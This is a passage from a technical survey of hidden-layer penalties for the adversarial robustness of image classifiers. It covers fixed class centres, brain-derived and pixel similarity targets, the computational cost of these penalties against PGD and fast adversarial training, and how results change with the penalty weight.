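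$$\mu_1=(10,\,0),\qquad \mu_2=(-5,\,8.66),\qquad \mu_3=(-5,\,-8.66).$$

The angle between any two centres is 120 degrees and the distance is 17.3, so each centre is 8.66 from the nearest class boundary. An input of class 1 with activations (7, 2) has a loss of ½(3² + 2²) = 6.5. With ten classes and enough units, the same rule gives angles of about 96 degrees and distances of 14.9.

Pang and colleagues justify the loss by arguing that it packs training examples more densely in activation space. Under cross-entropy, a network can always reduce its loss further by moving activations away from the boundary, so the activations tend to spread out. Squared distance gathers them around the class centres instead. Earlier theoretical work suggested that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification, and Pang and colleagues reason that dense clusters provide enough examples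 locally.

However, activations can form dense clusters even when the network was trained on few inputs near any given image. A small change to an image can still move its activations far from the cluster, and a loss measured on clean inputs doesn't penalise that. In the bound by Yang and colleagues, fixed centres set the distance from the activations to the boundary but don't constrain the Jacobian. A larger C doesn't help either, because the network must then stretch its inputs further to reach the centres.

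Pang and colleagues compared their loss with several alternatives on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-32, another standard convolutional network. The figures below are for 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| Cross-entropy, plus distance to learned centres | 92.8% | 4.3% |
| Cross-entropy computed from distances to equally spaced centres | 92.4% | 9.7% |
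| Squared distance to random fixed centres | 92.3% | 18.4% |
| Squared distance to equally spaced fixed centres | 92.7% | 24.8% |

Random centres gave about 70% of the improvement over cross-entropy, so most of the improvement came from switching to squared distance with fixed centres, not from the equal spacing. Pang and colleagues also used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Accuracy under SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as they increased the number of samples per estimate, approaching the PGD result. They interpreted this as evidence that gradient masking did not cause the robustness.

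### An attack aimed at the centres

Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of this defence to under 0.5% at the same perturbation size, ε = 0.031. They first found that the largest of the network's class scores was near 0 and the rest were near −200. The geometry explains these values, because if the scores are negative squared distances and C = 10, an input at its own centre scores 0 for the right class and about −222 for each of the other nine. The cross-entropy gradient is then too small for single precision, as it is when someone multiplies all the scores by 100. Dividing the scores by a constant reduced robust accuracy from 24% to 18%, which suggests that their scale had been obstructing the attack.

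They then dropped cross-entropy and had the attack minimise the squared distance to a wrong centre,

$$\|h(x')-\mu_i\|_2^2,$$

repeating the search for every wrong class i. This is close to their technique of matching the activations of an image from another class, except that the defence itself supplies the point to aim for.

The two papers disagree about the original evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues say it used cross-entropy and contained no adaptive attacks. Pang and colleagues describe adaptive attacks that maximise the distance to the correct centre or minimise the distance to a chosen wrong one, and report PGD results under these attacks.

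Even so, maximising the distance to the correct centre can miss adversarial examples. In the three-class example, moving the activations from (10, 0) to (30, 0) raises the loss from 0 to 200, but (10, 0) is still the nearest centre. Moving them 8.7 toward either of the other centres changes the answer but raises the loss to only about 38. An SPSA attack with the same objective would have the same problem, so agreement between PGD and SPSA doesn't rule it out. The attack on a chosen wrong centre avoids this, but trying only one wrong class per image can still miss examples that a search over all nine would find.

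Whatever explains the difference, each image on which the new attack succeeded has an adversarial example within the permitted ε, so fixed centres gave almost no robustness at this perturbation size. The test doesn't show whether other class-based targets work better. Ren and colleagues' penalty, for instance, sets a ratio of distances instead of fixed points, but they tested it only with FGSM and random noise.

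### Similarities recorded from the mouse visual cortex

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) used recordings of the mouse brain's responses to particular images, whereas Nassar and colleagues used only the shape of a spectrum from the mouse brain. Li, Brendel and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1). They repeated 100 of the photographs ten times each to find which neurons responded reliably, and gave those neurons more weight.

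The statistic is the similarity between two images, measured by the cosine of the angle between their response vectors after subtracting the average response. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The target is a matrix of these similarities for the 5,000 photographs that the mice saw once, or about 12.5 million pairs.

Single responses are too noisy to use directly. Similarities computed from single showings had a correlation of only 0.39 with those averaged over repeats. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict the neurons' responses and computed the similarities from its predictions, which raised the correlation to 0.73. The final target is an average over eight recording sessions.

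For a pair of images i and j, the penalty is

$$R_{ij}=\beta\,\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{network}})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{brain}})\big]^2.$$

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so errors there add more to the loss. For the same error of 0.3, a similarity of 0.8 with a target of 0.5 adds 0.30 before multiplying by β, while a similarity of 0.3 with a target of 0 adds only 0.10. Li and colleagues did not want to decide in advance which layer should resemble V1, so they computed the network's similarity as a weighted average over five layers and learned the weights during training. Nearly all the weight usually ended up on one early layer.

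They trained ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images, alternating between batches of these images and pairs of the photographs the mice had seen. They then searched for the smallest successful perturbation of each of 1,000 test images. For the ℓ2 norm they used an attack that follows the decision boundary, and for the ℓ∞ norm they used PGD with a wide range of step sizes. Two controls replaced the mouse target. One shuffled the matrix, keeping its values but assigning them to the wrong pairs of images. The other took similarities from a layer of VGG-19, an ordinary image classifier, because earlier work had found that layer most similar to V1.

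| Target | Median ℓ∞ perturbation | Median ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse target did best on both measures. But the shuffled matrix produced about half of the gain, and that half can't depend on which images look alike to a mouse. The gain is also small in absolute terms. A perturbation of 0.0034 is less than one step in an 8-bit image file, and the figure for an adversarially trained network was 0.029.

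The effect was larger against random noise. At the highest noise level, the network with the mouse target kept about 50% accuracy, while the ordinary network kept about 20%. Similarities computed from the raw recordings didn't give the same benefit, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the neurons' responses. They did not test the raw recordings against attacks.

In further tests, attacks that change only a few pixels worked equally well on all the networks. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against gradient masking, since masked gradients should have hindered those attacks too. It also means the mouse target gave no protection against such attacks.

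### A pixel-based control for the brain recordings

Li and colleagues derived their target from an artificial network's predictions, so it could reflect simple properties of the images as much as the brain. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) tested this in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* by computing the similarity of each pair of images directly from their pixels. These similarities correlated with the mouse target at 0.83.

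Replacing the mouse target with raw pixel similarities gave some robustness to random noise and to the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's answers. It did not help against FGSM examples made on a different network. Attias and colleagues then simplified the pixel target with a threshold, usually 0.8:

$$T_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S_{ij}^{\text{pixel}}>0.8\\ -1 & \text{if } S_{ij}^{\text{pixel}}<-0.8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

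(They use values just short of 1 and −1 because arctanh is infinite at 1 and −1.) A pair with a pixel similarity of 0.9 should then point in nearly the same direction in the hidden layer, and a pair with a similarity of 0.3 should be perpendicular.

A network trained toward this target, with everything else as in the experiment of Li and colleagues, did about as well against noise, transferred FGSM examples and the Boundary Attack as the network trained on mouse data. Both networks failed against SimBA, which changes the image along one coordinate at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence.

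The pixel target is a better control than the shuffled matrix because it preserves the structure of the mouse target without using brain data. It shows that the recordings weren't necessary for the benefits Attias and colleagues measured. However, they used only attacks without access to the network's gradients, so they did not show that the pixel target would match the mouse target under PGD.

Results with the thresholded target also suggest a mechanism. Attias and colleagues found that the earliest convolutional layer accounted for most of the effect, responding to very similar images as if they were slightly altered versions of one another. If a layer responds similarly to images that differ in fine detail, it should also respond less to fine detail that an attacker adds. Their analysis of the smallest successful perturbations fits this explanation, since the penalty mainly protected against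 high-frequency changes, which vary rapidly from pixel to pixel.

The protection is limited because the pairs are much further apart than a clean image and its adversarial copy. Two pixel vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart. Making a layer respond similarly to both doesn't prevent its response from changing sharply between them.

Another way to use recordings is to train a network to predict neurons' responses alongside its main task. Attias and colleagues describe work that did this with responses from macaque V1. Li and colleagues argue that matching similarities constrains a network more tightly than predicting responses does. The network predicts responses through an extra linear layer, which can compensate for many changes in the hidden layer that would alter the similarities.

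*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with recordings from V4 and IT, two later visual areas of the macaque brain. The networks were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks, although adversarial training should have made them more brain-like if robustness and similarity to the brain generally go together. They had also become less similar to the ordinary networks, so the training had changed their responses considerably without bringing them closer to the macaque's. The recordings came from later areas than V1, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from imitating V1. Together with the pixel control, it leaves little support for the idea that similarity to a brain is the source of robustness.

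### Labels, recordings and inputs

These targets differ in what they require beyond a network and a set of images.

| Penalty | What the penalty requires |
|---|---|
| Variational information bottleneck | Inputs only |
| Conditional entropy bottleneck | Inputs and labels |
| HSIC bottleneck | Inputs and labels |
| Fixed class centres | Inputs and labels |
| Similarity to mouse V1 | Recordings of responses to the same images |
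| Thresholded pixel similarity | Inputs only |

If a penalty needs only inputs, a developer could apply it to unlabelled images or use it during pretraining, before anyone has chosen a task. Penalties that use labels tie the hidden layers to one set of classes. With fixed class centres, adding a class changes the best position of every centre, so the developer would have to retrain the network or accept unequal spacing.

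Recordings are the most demanding requirement, but researchers only have to collect them once. The photographs shown to the animal need no labels and don't have to come from the classification task. Li and colleagues used the same mouse data to train networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. However, the animal restricts the choice of images. Li and colleagues used greyscale photographs because mice are not sensitive to the colours that matter in human vision. Attias and colleagues could also compute their target from colour images, including the CIFAR-10 training images.

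## The cost of computing the gradients

A penalty on a hidden-layer statistic removes the need to generate attacks, but computing the statistic and its gradient at every update also takes time and memory. The penalty should require less computation than the attacks it replaces, though the possible saving has shrunk since 2019, when researchers began to find ways to do adversarial training with little more computation than ordinary training.

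### One update through a spectral penalty

Suppose that a layer has N units and the network trains on batches of B inputs. One update with a penalty on the layer's covariance spectrum has five steps:

1. Run the batch through the network and record the layer's activations.
2. Subtract the mean and form the covariance matrix Σ. Each of its N² entries is an average of B products, so this takes about BN² multiplications.
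3. Find the eigenvalues of Σ and their eigenvectors, the directions whose variances the eigenvalues measure. The cost is proportional to N³.
4. Compare the eigenvalues with their targets, and compute the derivative of the penalty R with respect to each eigenvalue.
5. Carry these derivatives back to Σ, then to the activations and the weights.

The fifth step needs the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the covariance matrix. An eigenvector v of length 1 satisfies Σv = λv. If Σ changes by a small amount dΣ, both λ and v change, and

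$$d\Sigma\,v+\Sigma\,dv=d\lambda\,v+\lambda\,dv .$$

Multiplying both sides by vᵀ turns the term Σ dv into λvᵀdv, because Σ is symmetric, and this cancels the last term on the right. What remains is

$$d\lambda=v^\top d\Sigma\,v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\lambda}{\partial\Sigma}=vv^\top .$$

The change in the eigenvector has dropped out. A loss that depends only on eigenvalues therefore needs the eigenvectors but not their derivatives. For an input with activations h, the gradient of the penalty is

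$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial\Sigma}=\sum_n\frac{\partial R}{\partial\lambda_n}\,v_nv_n^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial h}=\frac{2}{B}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial\Sigma}\,(h-\mu).$$

The two-unit layer with eigenvalues 3.6 and 0.4 has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. With a flat target of 2 and 2 and a penalty on squared differences, the derivatives with respect to the eigenvalues are 3.2 and −3.2, which gives

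$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial\Sigma}=\frac{3.2}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}-\frac{3.2}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&3.2\\3.2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The penalty pushes only on the covariance between the units, which has to fall from 1.6 to 0. The diagonal entries are zero because the variances are already 2.

### Eigenvectors of close eigenvalues

A loss that did depend on the eigenvectors would need their derivatives as well:

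$$dv_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{v_j^\top d\Sigma\,v_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,v_j .$$

When two eigenvalues are close, the denominator is small and the eigenvectors are very sensitive to changes in the covariance. For example, if two uncorrelated units have variances 2.001 and 1.999, the eigenvectors lie along the axes. Raising the covariance between the units from 0 to 0.001 rotates the eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees but changes the eigenvalues by only about 0.0004.

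Wang, Dang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Differentiable SVD*, estimated how often eigenvalues come this close by generating 10,000 random covariance matrices of each size. At 150 dimensions, more than 0.1% of the matrices had two eigenvalues within about 0.001 of each other. At a rate of 0.1% per batch, the chance of at least one such matrix in 1,000 batches is 63%. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a whitening layer that requires eigenvector derivatives. More than half of 18 attempts failed with four dimensions, and every attempt failed with more.

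There are ways to limit the damage. *Backpropagation-Friendly Eigendecomposition* (2019) describes a hybrid method that finds the eigenvectors by a standard decomposition but takes their gradients from power iteration, a procedure that finds an eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Wang, Dang and colleagues instead replace the troublesome factor with the first few terms of a series:

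$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\left(1+\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i}+\dots+\Big(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i}\Big)^{K}\right).$$

For eigenvalues of 2 and 1.999, the exact factor is 1,000, and the first ten terms add up to about 5. The approximation is poor when eigenvalues are this close, but it keeps the gradient from exploding.

A power-law target inevitably places some eigenvalues close together. If the tenth eigenvalue is 0.5 and α = 1, the targets for the 999th and 1,000th differ by only 0.000005. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, the function *torch.linalg.eigh* returns both eigenvalues and eigenvectors. According to its documentation, gradients through the eigenvectors become unstable when two eigenvalues are close. The penalties of Nassar and colleagues and of Gerum and colleagues use only eigenvalues, so they can be computed with a companion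 function that returns only eigenvalues and whose gradients are always numerically stable.

These gradients can still jump when two eigenvalues cross. The nth eigenvalue in the sorted list then has a different eigenvector v, so vvᵀ changes abruptly even though its size stays the same.

### One decomposition per epoch

With fresh eigenvalues for every batch, each update requires a decomposition for each penalised layer. Nassar and colleagues avoid most of this work. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), they decompose each layer's covariance over the full training set and store the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix V. For each batch they then form the batch covariance Σ_B and use the approximation

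$$\hat\lambda_n=\big(V^\top\Sigma_B V\big)_{nn}=v_n^\top\Sigma_B\,v_n ,$$

which is the variance of the batch along the nth stored direction. They hold V fixed and pass gradients only through Σ_B. The derivative of the approximate eigenvalue is v_nv_nᵀ, the same formula as for an exact one, so holding V fixed introduces no error beyond that in the eigenvectors themselves. It also removes the jumps at crossings, because each direction keeps its place for the whole epoch.

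MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 1,500 has 40 updates, and one decomposition per layer replaces 40. The overall saving is smaller than that suggests, because the method adds other work. For a layer of 1,000 units, one epoch requires roughly the following numbers of multiplications before the gradients pass back:

| Step | Fresh decomposition for each batch | Stored eigenvectors |
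|---|---|---|
| Covariances of the batches | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| Covariance of the full training set | None | 60 billion |
| Products of batch covariances and stored eigenvectors | None | 40 billion |
| Decompositions | 40 | 1 |

Storing the eigenvectors avoids 39 decompositions but adds 100 billion multiplications and an extra forward pass over the training set. This reduces the arithmetic only if a decomposition takes more than about 2.6 billion multiplications, or 2.6N³. A full decomposition usually takes several times N³, and its steps are harder to run in parallel than those of a matrix product. PyTorch's decomposition function also makes the GPU synchronise with the CPU.

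Both columns nevertheless grow at the same rate. Nassar and colleagues use batches 1.5 times as large as the widest layer, so computing that layer's covariance alone takes 1.5N³ operations. With either method, doubling the width requires about eight times as much computation per update.

This amount of computation is tolerable in a dense network. Passing a batch through a layer with N inputs and N outputs also takes BN² multiplications, so forming the covariance takes about as much computation as running the layer a second time. The covariance adds relatively more computation in convolutional layers because they reuse a few small filters across many positions. Nassar and colleagues treat every channel at every position as a separate unit, so 32 channels on an 11 by 11 grid would count as 3,872 units. Computing those activations from 16 channels with 3 by 3 filters takes about 0.56 million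 multiplications per image, while computing their covariance takes 15 million.

The unmodified method is impossible to use on larger networks. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, each of the first layers has 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, or 65,536 units. The covariance matrix of one such layer would take up 17 gigabytes in single precision. A batch with at least as many inputs as units would need at least 65,536 images, but the CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000.

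### Outdated eigenvectors

As the weights change during an epoch, the true eigenvectors rotate away from the stored ones. Each measured variance then mixes variances from several true directions, just as noise did in the mouse recordings. Suppose the first eigenvalue is 1 and the thousandth is 0.001, exactly on target. A rotation of 2 degrees between these two directions raises the measured value of the thousandth to 0.0022. This is more than twice the target, so the penalty pushes the tail down. Outdated directions can only make the measured spectrum flatter than the true one, so correcting for this error tends to make the true spectrum steeper than the target.

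Nassar and colleagues justify the approximation in the limit of a vanishingly small learning rate, which is why they trained at 0.0001. One reviewer of their paper asked for an estimate of the error at a finite learning rate and warned that the method might not scale to datasets such as CIFAR-10, on which networks generally need a large initial learning rate to reach competitive accuracy.

The learning rate has to be low because the stored eigenvectors go out of date, not because of the spectral penalty itself. A developer could avoid the problem by recomputing the decomposition for every batch. Refreshing the eigenvectors ten times per epoch would allow a higher learning rate, but would require nine more decompositions per epoch.

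### Batches as large as the layer

The need for large batches is a separate problem. After subtracting the mean, a batch of 128 inputs can vary along at most 127 directions. The covariance matrix of a 1,000-unit layer would therefore have at least 873 eigenvalues of zero in every batch, whatever the layer's true spectrum, and each would be penalized as too small. Even a batch with slightly more inputs than the layer has units distorts the spectrum considerably.

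The same reviewer pointed out that the convolutional network's batches of 6,000 could exceed a GPU's memory on harder datasets. With batches that large, an epoch of MNIST also has only ten weight updates, compared with 469 for batches of 128, and each update is small at a learning rate of 0.0001. The number of epochs needed may therefore add more to the training time than the decompositions do.

Nassar and colleagues call the batch-size requirement unavoidable. That is true if the developer decomposes each batch separately, but less clear if the developer uses stored eigenvectors. A batch's variance along a fixed direction is an unbiased estimate of the true variance, even when the batch has fewer inputs than the layer has units. For normally distributed activations, the estimate's relative error is about √(2/B) for a batch of B inputs, or 12.5% when B is 128. Smaller batches might therefore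 work with stored eigenvectors, although they would mean more updates per epoch, so the eigenvectors could drift further.

### Jacobian penalties and random projections

The exact Jacobian penalty sums the squared length of every output's gradient with respect to the input. Each output's gradient requires its own backward pass, which computes derivatives layer by layer from the output back to the input. That makes ten passes for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. Training must then differentiate the penalty again, this time with respect to the weights.

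Jakubovitz and Giryes describe the overhead as one additional backward step per update, but that step has to handle the gradients of all the outputs. They limit the total computation by adding the penalty only after ordinary training has finished. They also note that an older penalty on the differences between outputs' gradients requires a term for every pair of classes, so 1,000 classes would require 499,500 terms, compared with 1,000 for their penalty.

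Hoffman and colleagues made the cost almost independent of the number of outputs. If u is a random vector of length 1 with one entry for each of the C outputs, then

$$\|J\|_F^2=C\;\mathbb{E}_u\|u^\top J\|_2^2 .$$

The vector uᵀJ is the gradient of a single number, the sum of the scores weighted by u, so one backward pass computes it. For the earlier network B, whose two outputs have gradients of length 1 and 30, a single random u gives an estimate between 2 and 1,800. The average over random u is 901, which is the exact value.

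These noisy estimates are usable because their errors partly cancel across a batch. With n projections per input and B inputs per batch, the error is proportional to 1/√(nB), so a batch of 100 has about a tenth of the error of a single input. In an MNIST experiment with batches of 100, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy or Jacobian norm between using one projection and computing the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without a penalty. The largest increase they observed was about twofold, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

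Yang and colleagues had a problem closer to that of the spectral penalty. They wanted to reduce the largest singular value of the hidden layer's Jacobian, but differentiating it automatically took too much time and memory. The largest singular value of a weight matrix takes much less computation. If σ is that value and u and v are its singular vectors, the derivative of σ² with respect to the matrix is 2σuvᵀ, which has the same form as the derivative vvᵀ of a covariance eigenvalue. When the learning rate is small, they keep the singular vectors from earlier updates and refresh them with one power iteration every ten updates. Each iteration takes a few multiplications by the weight matrix, regardless of batch size.

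### Penalties that compare pairs of inputs

The HSIC bottleneck compares every pair of inputs in a batch, so its computation grows with the square of the batch size. With a simple kernel, it takes about B²N multiplications per layer for a batch of B inputs and a layer of N units. For 128 inputs and 512 units, that is 8 million, compared with 34 million for the layer's covariance. HSIC therefore takes fewer multiplications than a covariance when the batch is smaller than the layer and more when it is larger, and it needs no decomposition. Penalties that pull activations toward fixed class centres take even less computation, because they need only one distance per input.

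### PGD training and its cheaper variants

Each step of a PGD attack requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. Shafahi et al. (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with K attack steps therefore needs about K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, because it takes K passes to build the attack and one to update the weights. On CIFAR-10, they report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, which is 6.9 times as long.

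"Adversarial Training for Free!" describes a method that removes nearly all of the extra computation in adversarial training. The backward pass in ordinary training already computes most of what an attack needs, so the same pass can give the gradients with respect to both the weights and the input. The method uses the first to update the weights and the second to update the perturbation. To give the attack several steps, it trains on the same batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of updates stays the same. The final perturbation becomes the starting point for the next batch.

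With m = 8, this "free" adversarial training took 785 minutes and matched the robust accuracy of seven-step PGD training. However, repeating each batch more times (increasing m) lowered clean accuracy.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM. They start from a random point within the permitted region, take a single attack step and then update the weights. Each update needs two backward passes, so an epoch takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. They saved more time with general techniques for fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. When all three methods used these techniques, training on CIFAR-10 took about 12 minutes for the single-step method, 21 for the free method and 69 for seven-step PGD.

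Single-step training can fail suddenly, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the single-step attack it trains on, but its accuracy under PGD falls to zero. In their experiments, this happened when the attack started from the clean image and when it took a step of 2ε from a random point. A step of 1.25ε from a random point avoided the problem.

These variants weaken the argument for using hidden-layer penalties to save computation. Single-step adversarial training needs about as much computation as a Jacobian penalty with one random projection. The free method adds almost no computation to ordinary training and, unlike a spectral penalty, doesn't need batches of thousands of images.

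### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, proposed another penalty in August 2026. It is designed for networks of ReLU units. If z is the vector entering the ReLUs of a layer, their combined effect on this vector is the same as removing its component along a single direction v:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^\top)\,z .$$

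For z = (3, −4, −3), the direction is v = (0, −0.8, −0.6). The component of z along v is 5, and subtracting 5v from z gives (3, 0, 0), which is also the output of the ReLUs. The ReLUs change z by (0, 4, 3).

The method passes this change at each layer through the remaining layers, without their ReLUs, to get a vector φ in the space of the network's scores. The penalty multiplies φ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the scores, and measures how much this changes the network's own prediction. Training therefore discourages large values of φ, which Johnson and Rim associate with directions in which the network amplifies small input changes.

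Unlike gradient and Jacobian penalties, the calculation does not differentiate with respect to the input. The spectral penalty also avoids this, but φ, unlike a covariance, depends on how the network processes one particular input.

Johnson and Rim timed their method on MNIST with an NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU and batches of 30. An epoch took 12.7 seconds. For PGD training with K steps, they found that an epoch took about

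$$T(K)=5.4+2.65K\ \text{seconds}.$$

Johnson and Rim's penalty takes as much time to compute as 2.8 attack steps. Training with it is 8.7 times faster than 40-step training, which took 110.5 seconds per epoch, but slower than training with a single attack step, which took 7.8 seconds. They acknowledge that single-step methods require less compute.

The formula also shows that K + 1 is only a rough guide. Each attack step added about half the time of an ordinary epoch to each epoch of training, probably because it needs no weight gradients and no weight update. Forty steps therefore made training about 20 times slower, not 41 times.

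The time per epoch doesn't capture all the computation the method needs. Johnson and Rim trained for up to 70 epochs and selected the best of 25 random starting points by validation accuracy. The penalty also takes more computation in deeper networks, because the forward calculation grows with the number of layers. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, adds layers because the method has to rewrite it as ReLU layers. In their network, four of the seven ReLU layers came from two max-pooling layers. The resulting network matched 40-step PGD training only against very small perturbations.

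### Cost by method

The measured ratios below come from different networks and GPUs, so small differences between them mean little. B is the batch size, N the number of units in a penalised layer and K the number of attack steps.

| Method | Main extra work per update | Time relative to ordinary training | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed class centres | About BN operations | — | — |
| HSIC bottleneck | About B²N operations per layer | — | — |
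| Spectral penalty, fresh decompositions | BN² operations and one decomposition per layer | — | — |
| Spectral penalty, stored eigenvectors | BN² + N³ operations per layer, plus one decomposition per epoch | — | — |
| Exact Jacobian penalty | One backward pass per output | — | — |
| Jacobian penalty, one random projection | One backward pass | 1.3 to 2 | Hoffman and colleagues |
| PGD training, K = 7 | Seven forward and backward passes | 6.9 | Shafahi and colleagues |
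| PGD training, K = 40 | Forty forward and backward passes | About 20 | Johnson and Rim |
| Free adversarial training | Almost none | 1.0 | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Training with one attack step | One forward and backward pass | 1.4 | Johnson and Rim |
| Penalty without input gradients | A longer forward pass | 2.4 | Johnson and Rim |

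## Choosing the weight of the penalty

The penalty's weight, β, determines how close the network gets to the target when the target conflicts with the task. Finding a good value usually means training several networks, and the timings above are for a single training run.

### A one-parameter example

At each update, gradient descent changes the network's weights θ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\nabla R\big),$$

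where η is the learning rate. Training settles where the two gradients cancel. Suppose that a network has a single weight w, that the task loss is (w − 3)²/2 and that the penalty has its target at w = 1. With the squared penalty β(w − 1)²/2, the gradients cancel at

$$w=\frac{3+\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

This approaches 1 as β grows but never reaches it, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the target, where the task's gradient is still −2. The absolute penalty β|w − 1| has a gradient of size β however close w is to the target, so it gives w = 3 − β when β is below 2 and exactly 1 when β is 2 or more.

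| β | Final w, squared penalty | Final w, absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1 |

A large β makes either penalty harder to train with. Under the squared penalty with β = 100, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate is above about 0.02. Under the absolute penalty with β = 5, the gradient is about 3 just above the target and −7 just below it. At a learning rate of 0.1, w therefore keeps jumping back and forth across the target in steps of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and it settles only if the learning rate shrinks.

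### The two spectral penalties

Gerum and colleagues use an absolute penalty on the fitted exponent, so a finite β can be enough to bring the exponent exactly to its target. The smallest sufficient β is the rate at which the task loss would fall if the exponent moved away from the target, and nobody knows this rate before training. If a shift of 0.1 would lower the task loss by 0.02, for example, β has to be at least 0.2.

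The penalty of Nassar and colleagues combines both forms. Its squared term weakens near the target, but its extra term keeps a constant slope for any eigenvalue above the target. A big enough β can therefore hold an eigenvalue exactly at its target if a larger eigenvalue would lower the task loss. If a smaller one would lower the loss, the eigenvalue always settles somewhat below its target. The constant slope is small because the formula divides β by the number of units. With β = 5 and 2,000 units, it is 0.0025 per unit of the ratio between eigenvalue and target.

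### Sweeps with the spectral penalties

Nassar and colleagues tried β = 1, 2 and 5. They showed the best result in the main text and the others in an appendix. One reviewer asked what "best" meant, and the published version doesn't define it. Another noticed that the three values hardly changed the spectrum of the shallow network and suggested a wider range.

The optimiser may explain why β had so little effect. Nassar and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Once the penalty supplies most of the gradient, multiplying β by 5 multiplies both the gradient and the average by about 5, so the step stays nearly the same. All three values of β may have been large enough for this to happen.

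Nassar and colleagues did not tune the weight of the Jacobian penalty that they used for comparison. They penalised the gradient of the loss but took the weight, 0.01, from Hoffman and colleagues, who had penalised the derivatives of the network's outputs. The Jacobian penalty still gave more robustness than the spectral penalty, for which they tried three weights.

Gerum and colleagues compared a weak penalty (β = 0.1) with a strong one (β = 1) across their range of target exponents. In the shallow network, the strong penalty brought the exponent to its target earlier in training. It also gave greater robustness, but it did not improve clean accuracy over the unpenalised network at any target exponent. The weak penalty slightly improved clean accuracy when the exponent was above 1.5.

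| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | Only the weak penalty beat no penalty | Strong penalty generally better |
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | Only the weak penalty beat no penalty | Strong penalty better |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Neither beat no penalty | Strong penalty better under PGD only |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Weak penalty better | Strong penalty better |

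Choosing β by clean accuracy would therefore give 0.1 for most of these networks, while choosing it by robustness would give 1. The sweep tested only these two values, so we can't tell from it whether a β above 1 would help further.

The comparison also complicates the evidence that the exponent itself affects robustness. In the shallow network, the strong penalty tended to give more robustness than the weak one even where both had produced similar exponents, so the exponent can't account for that difference. In the control, a penalised network was exactly as robust as an unpenalised one with the same exponent, but this control used only the weak penalty and doesn't rule out a separate effect of the strong one.

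### A narrow peak for the HSIC bottleneck

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep. On CIFAR-10, they held the weight of the label term, β_y, at 0.05 and varied the weight of the input term, β_x. Without the penalty, the same network had 95.32% accuracy on clean images and 8.57% under a 20-step PGD attack.

| β_x | HSIC with the input | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
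| 0.001 | 43.48 | 95.36% | 2.91% |
| 0.002 | 43.15 | 95.55% | 2.29% |
| 0.003 | 41.95 | 95.51% | 3.98% |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.45% | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.44% | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.35% | 34.85% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.13% | 15.80% |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 95.13% | 8.43% |
| 0.009 | 3.96 | 94.70% | 10.83% |
| 0.010 | 4.09 | 92.33% | 2.90% |

Robust accuracy more than halves when β_x goes from 0.006 to 0.007. At six of the ten values of β_x, the penalised network did worse under attack than the unpenalised one. Clean accuracy does not indicate this loss of robustness. It is highest at 0.002, where robust accuracy is lowest.

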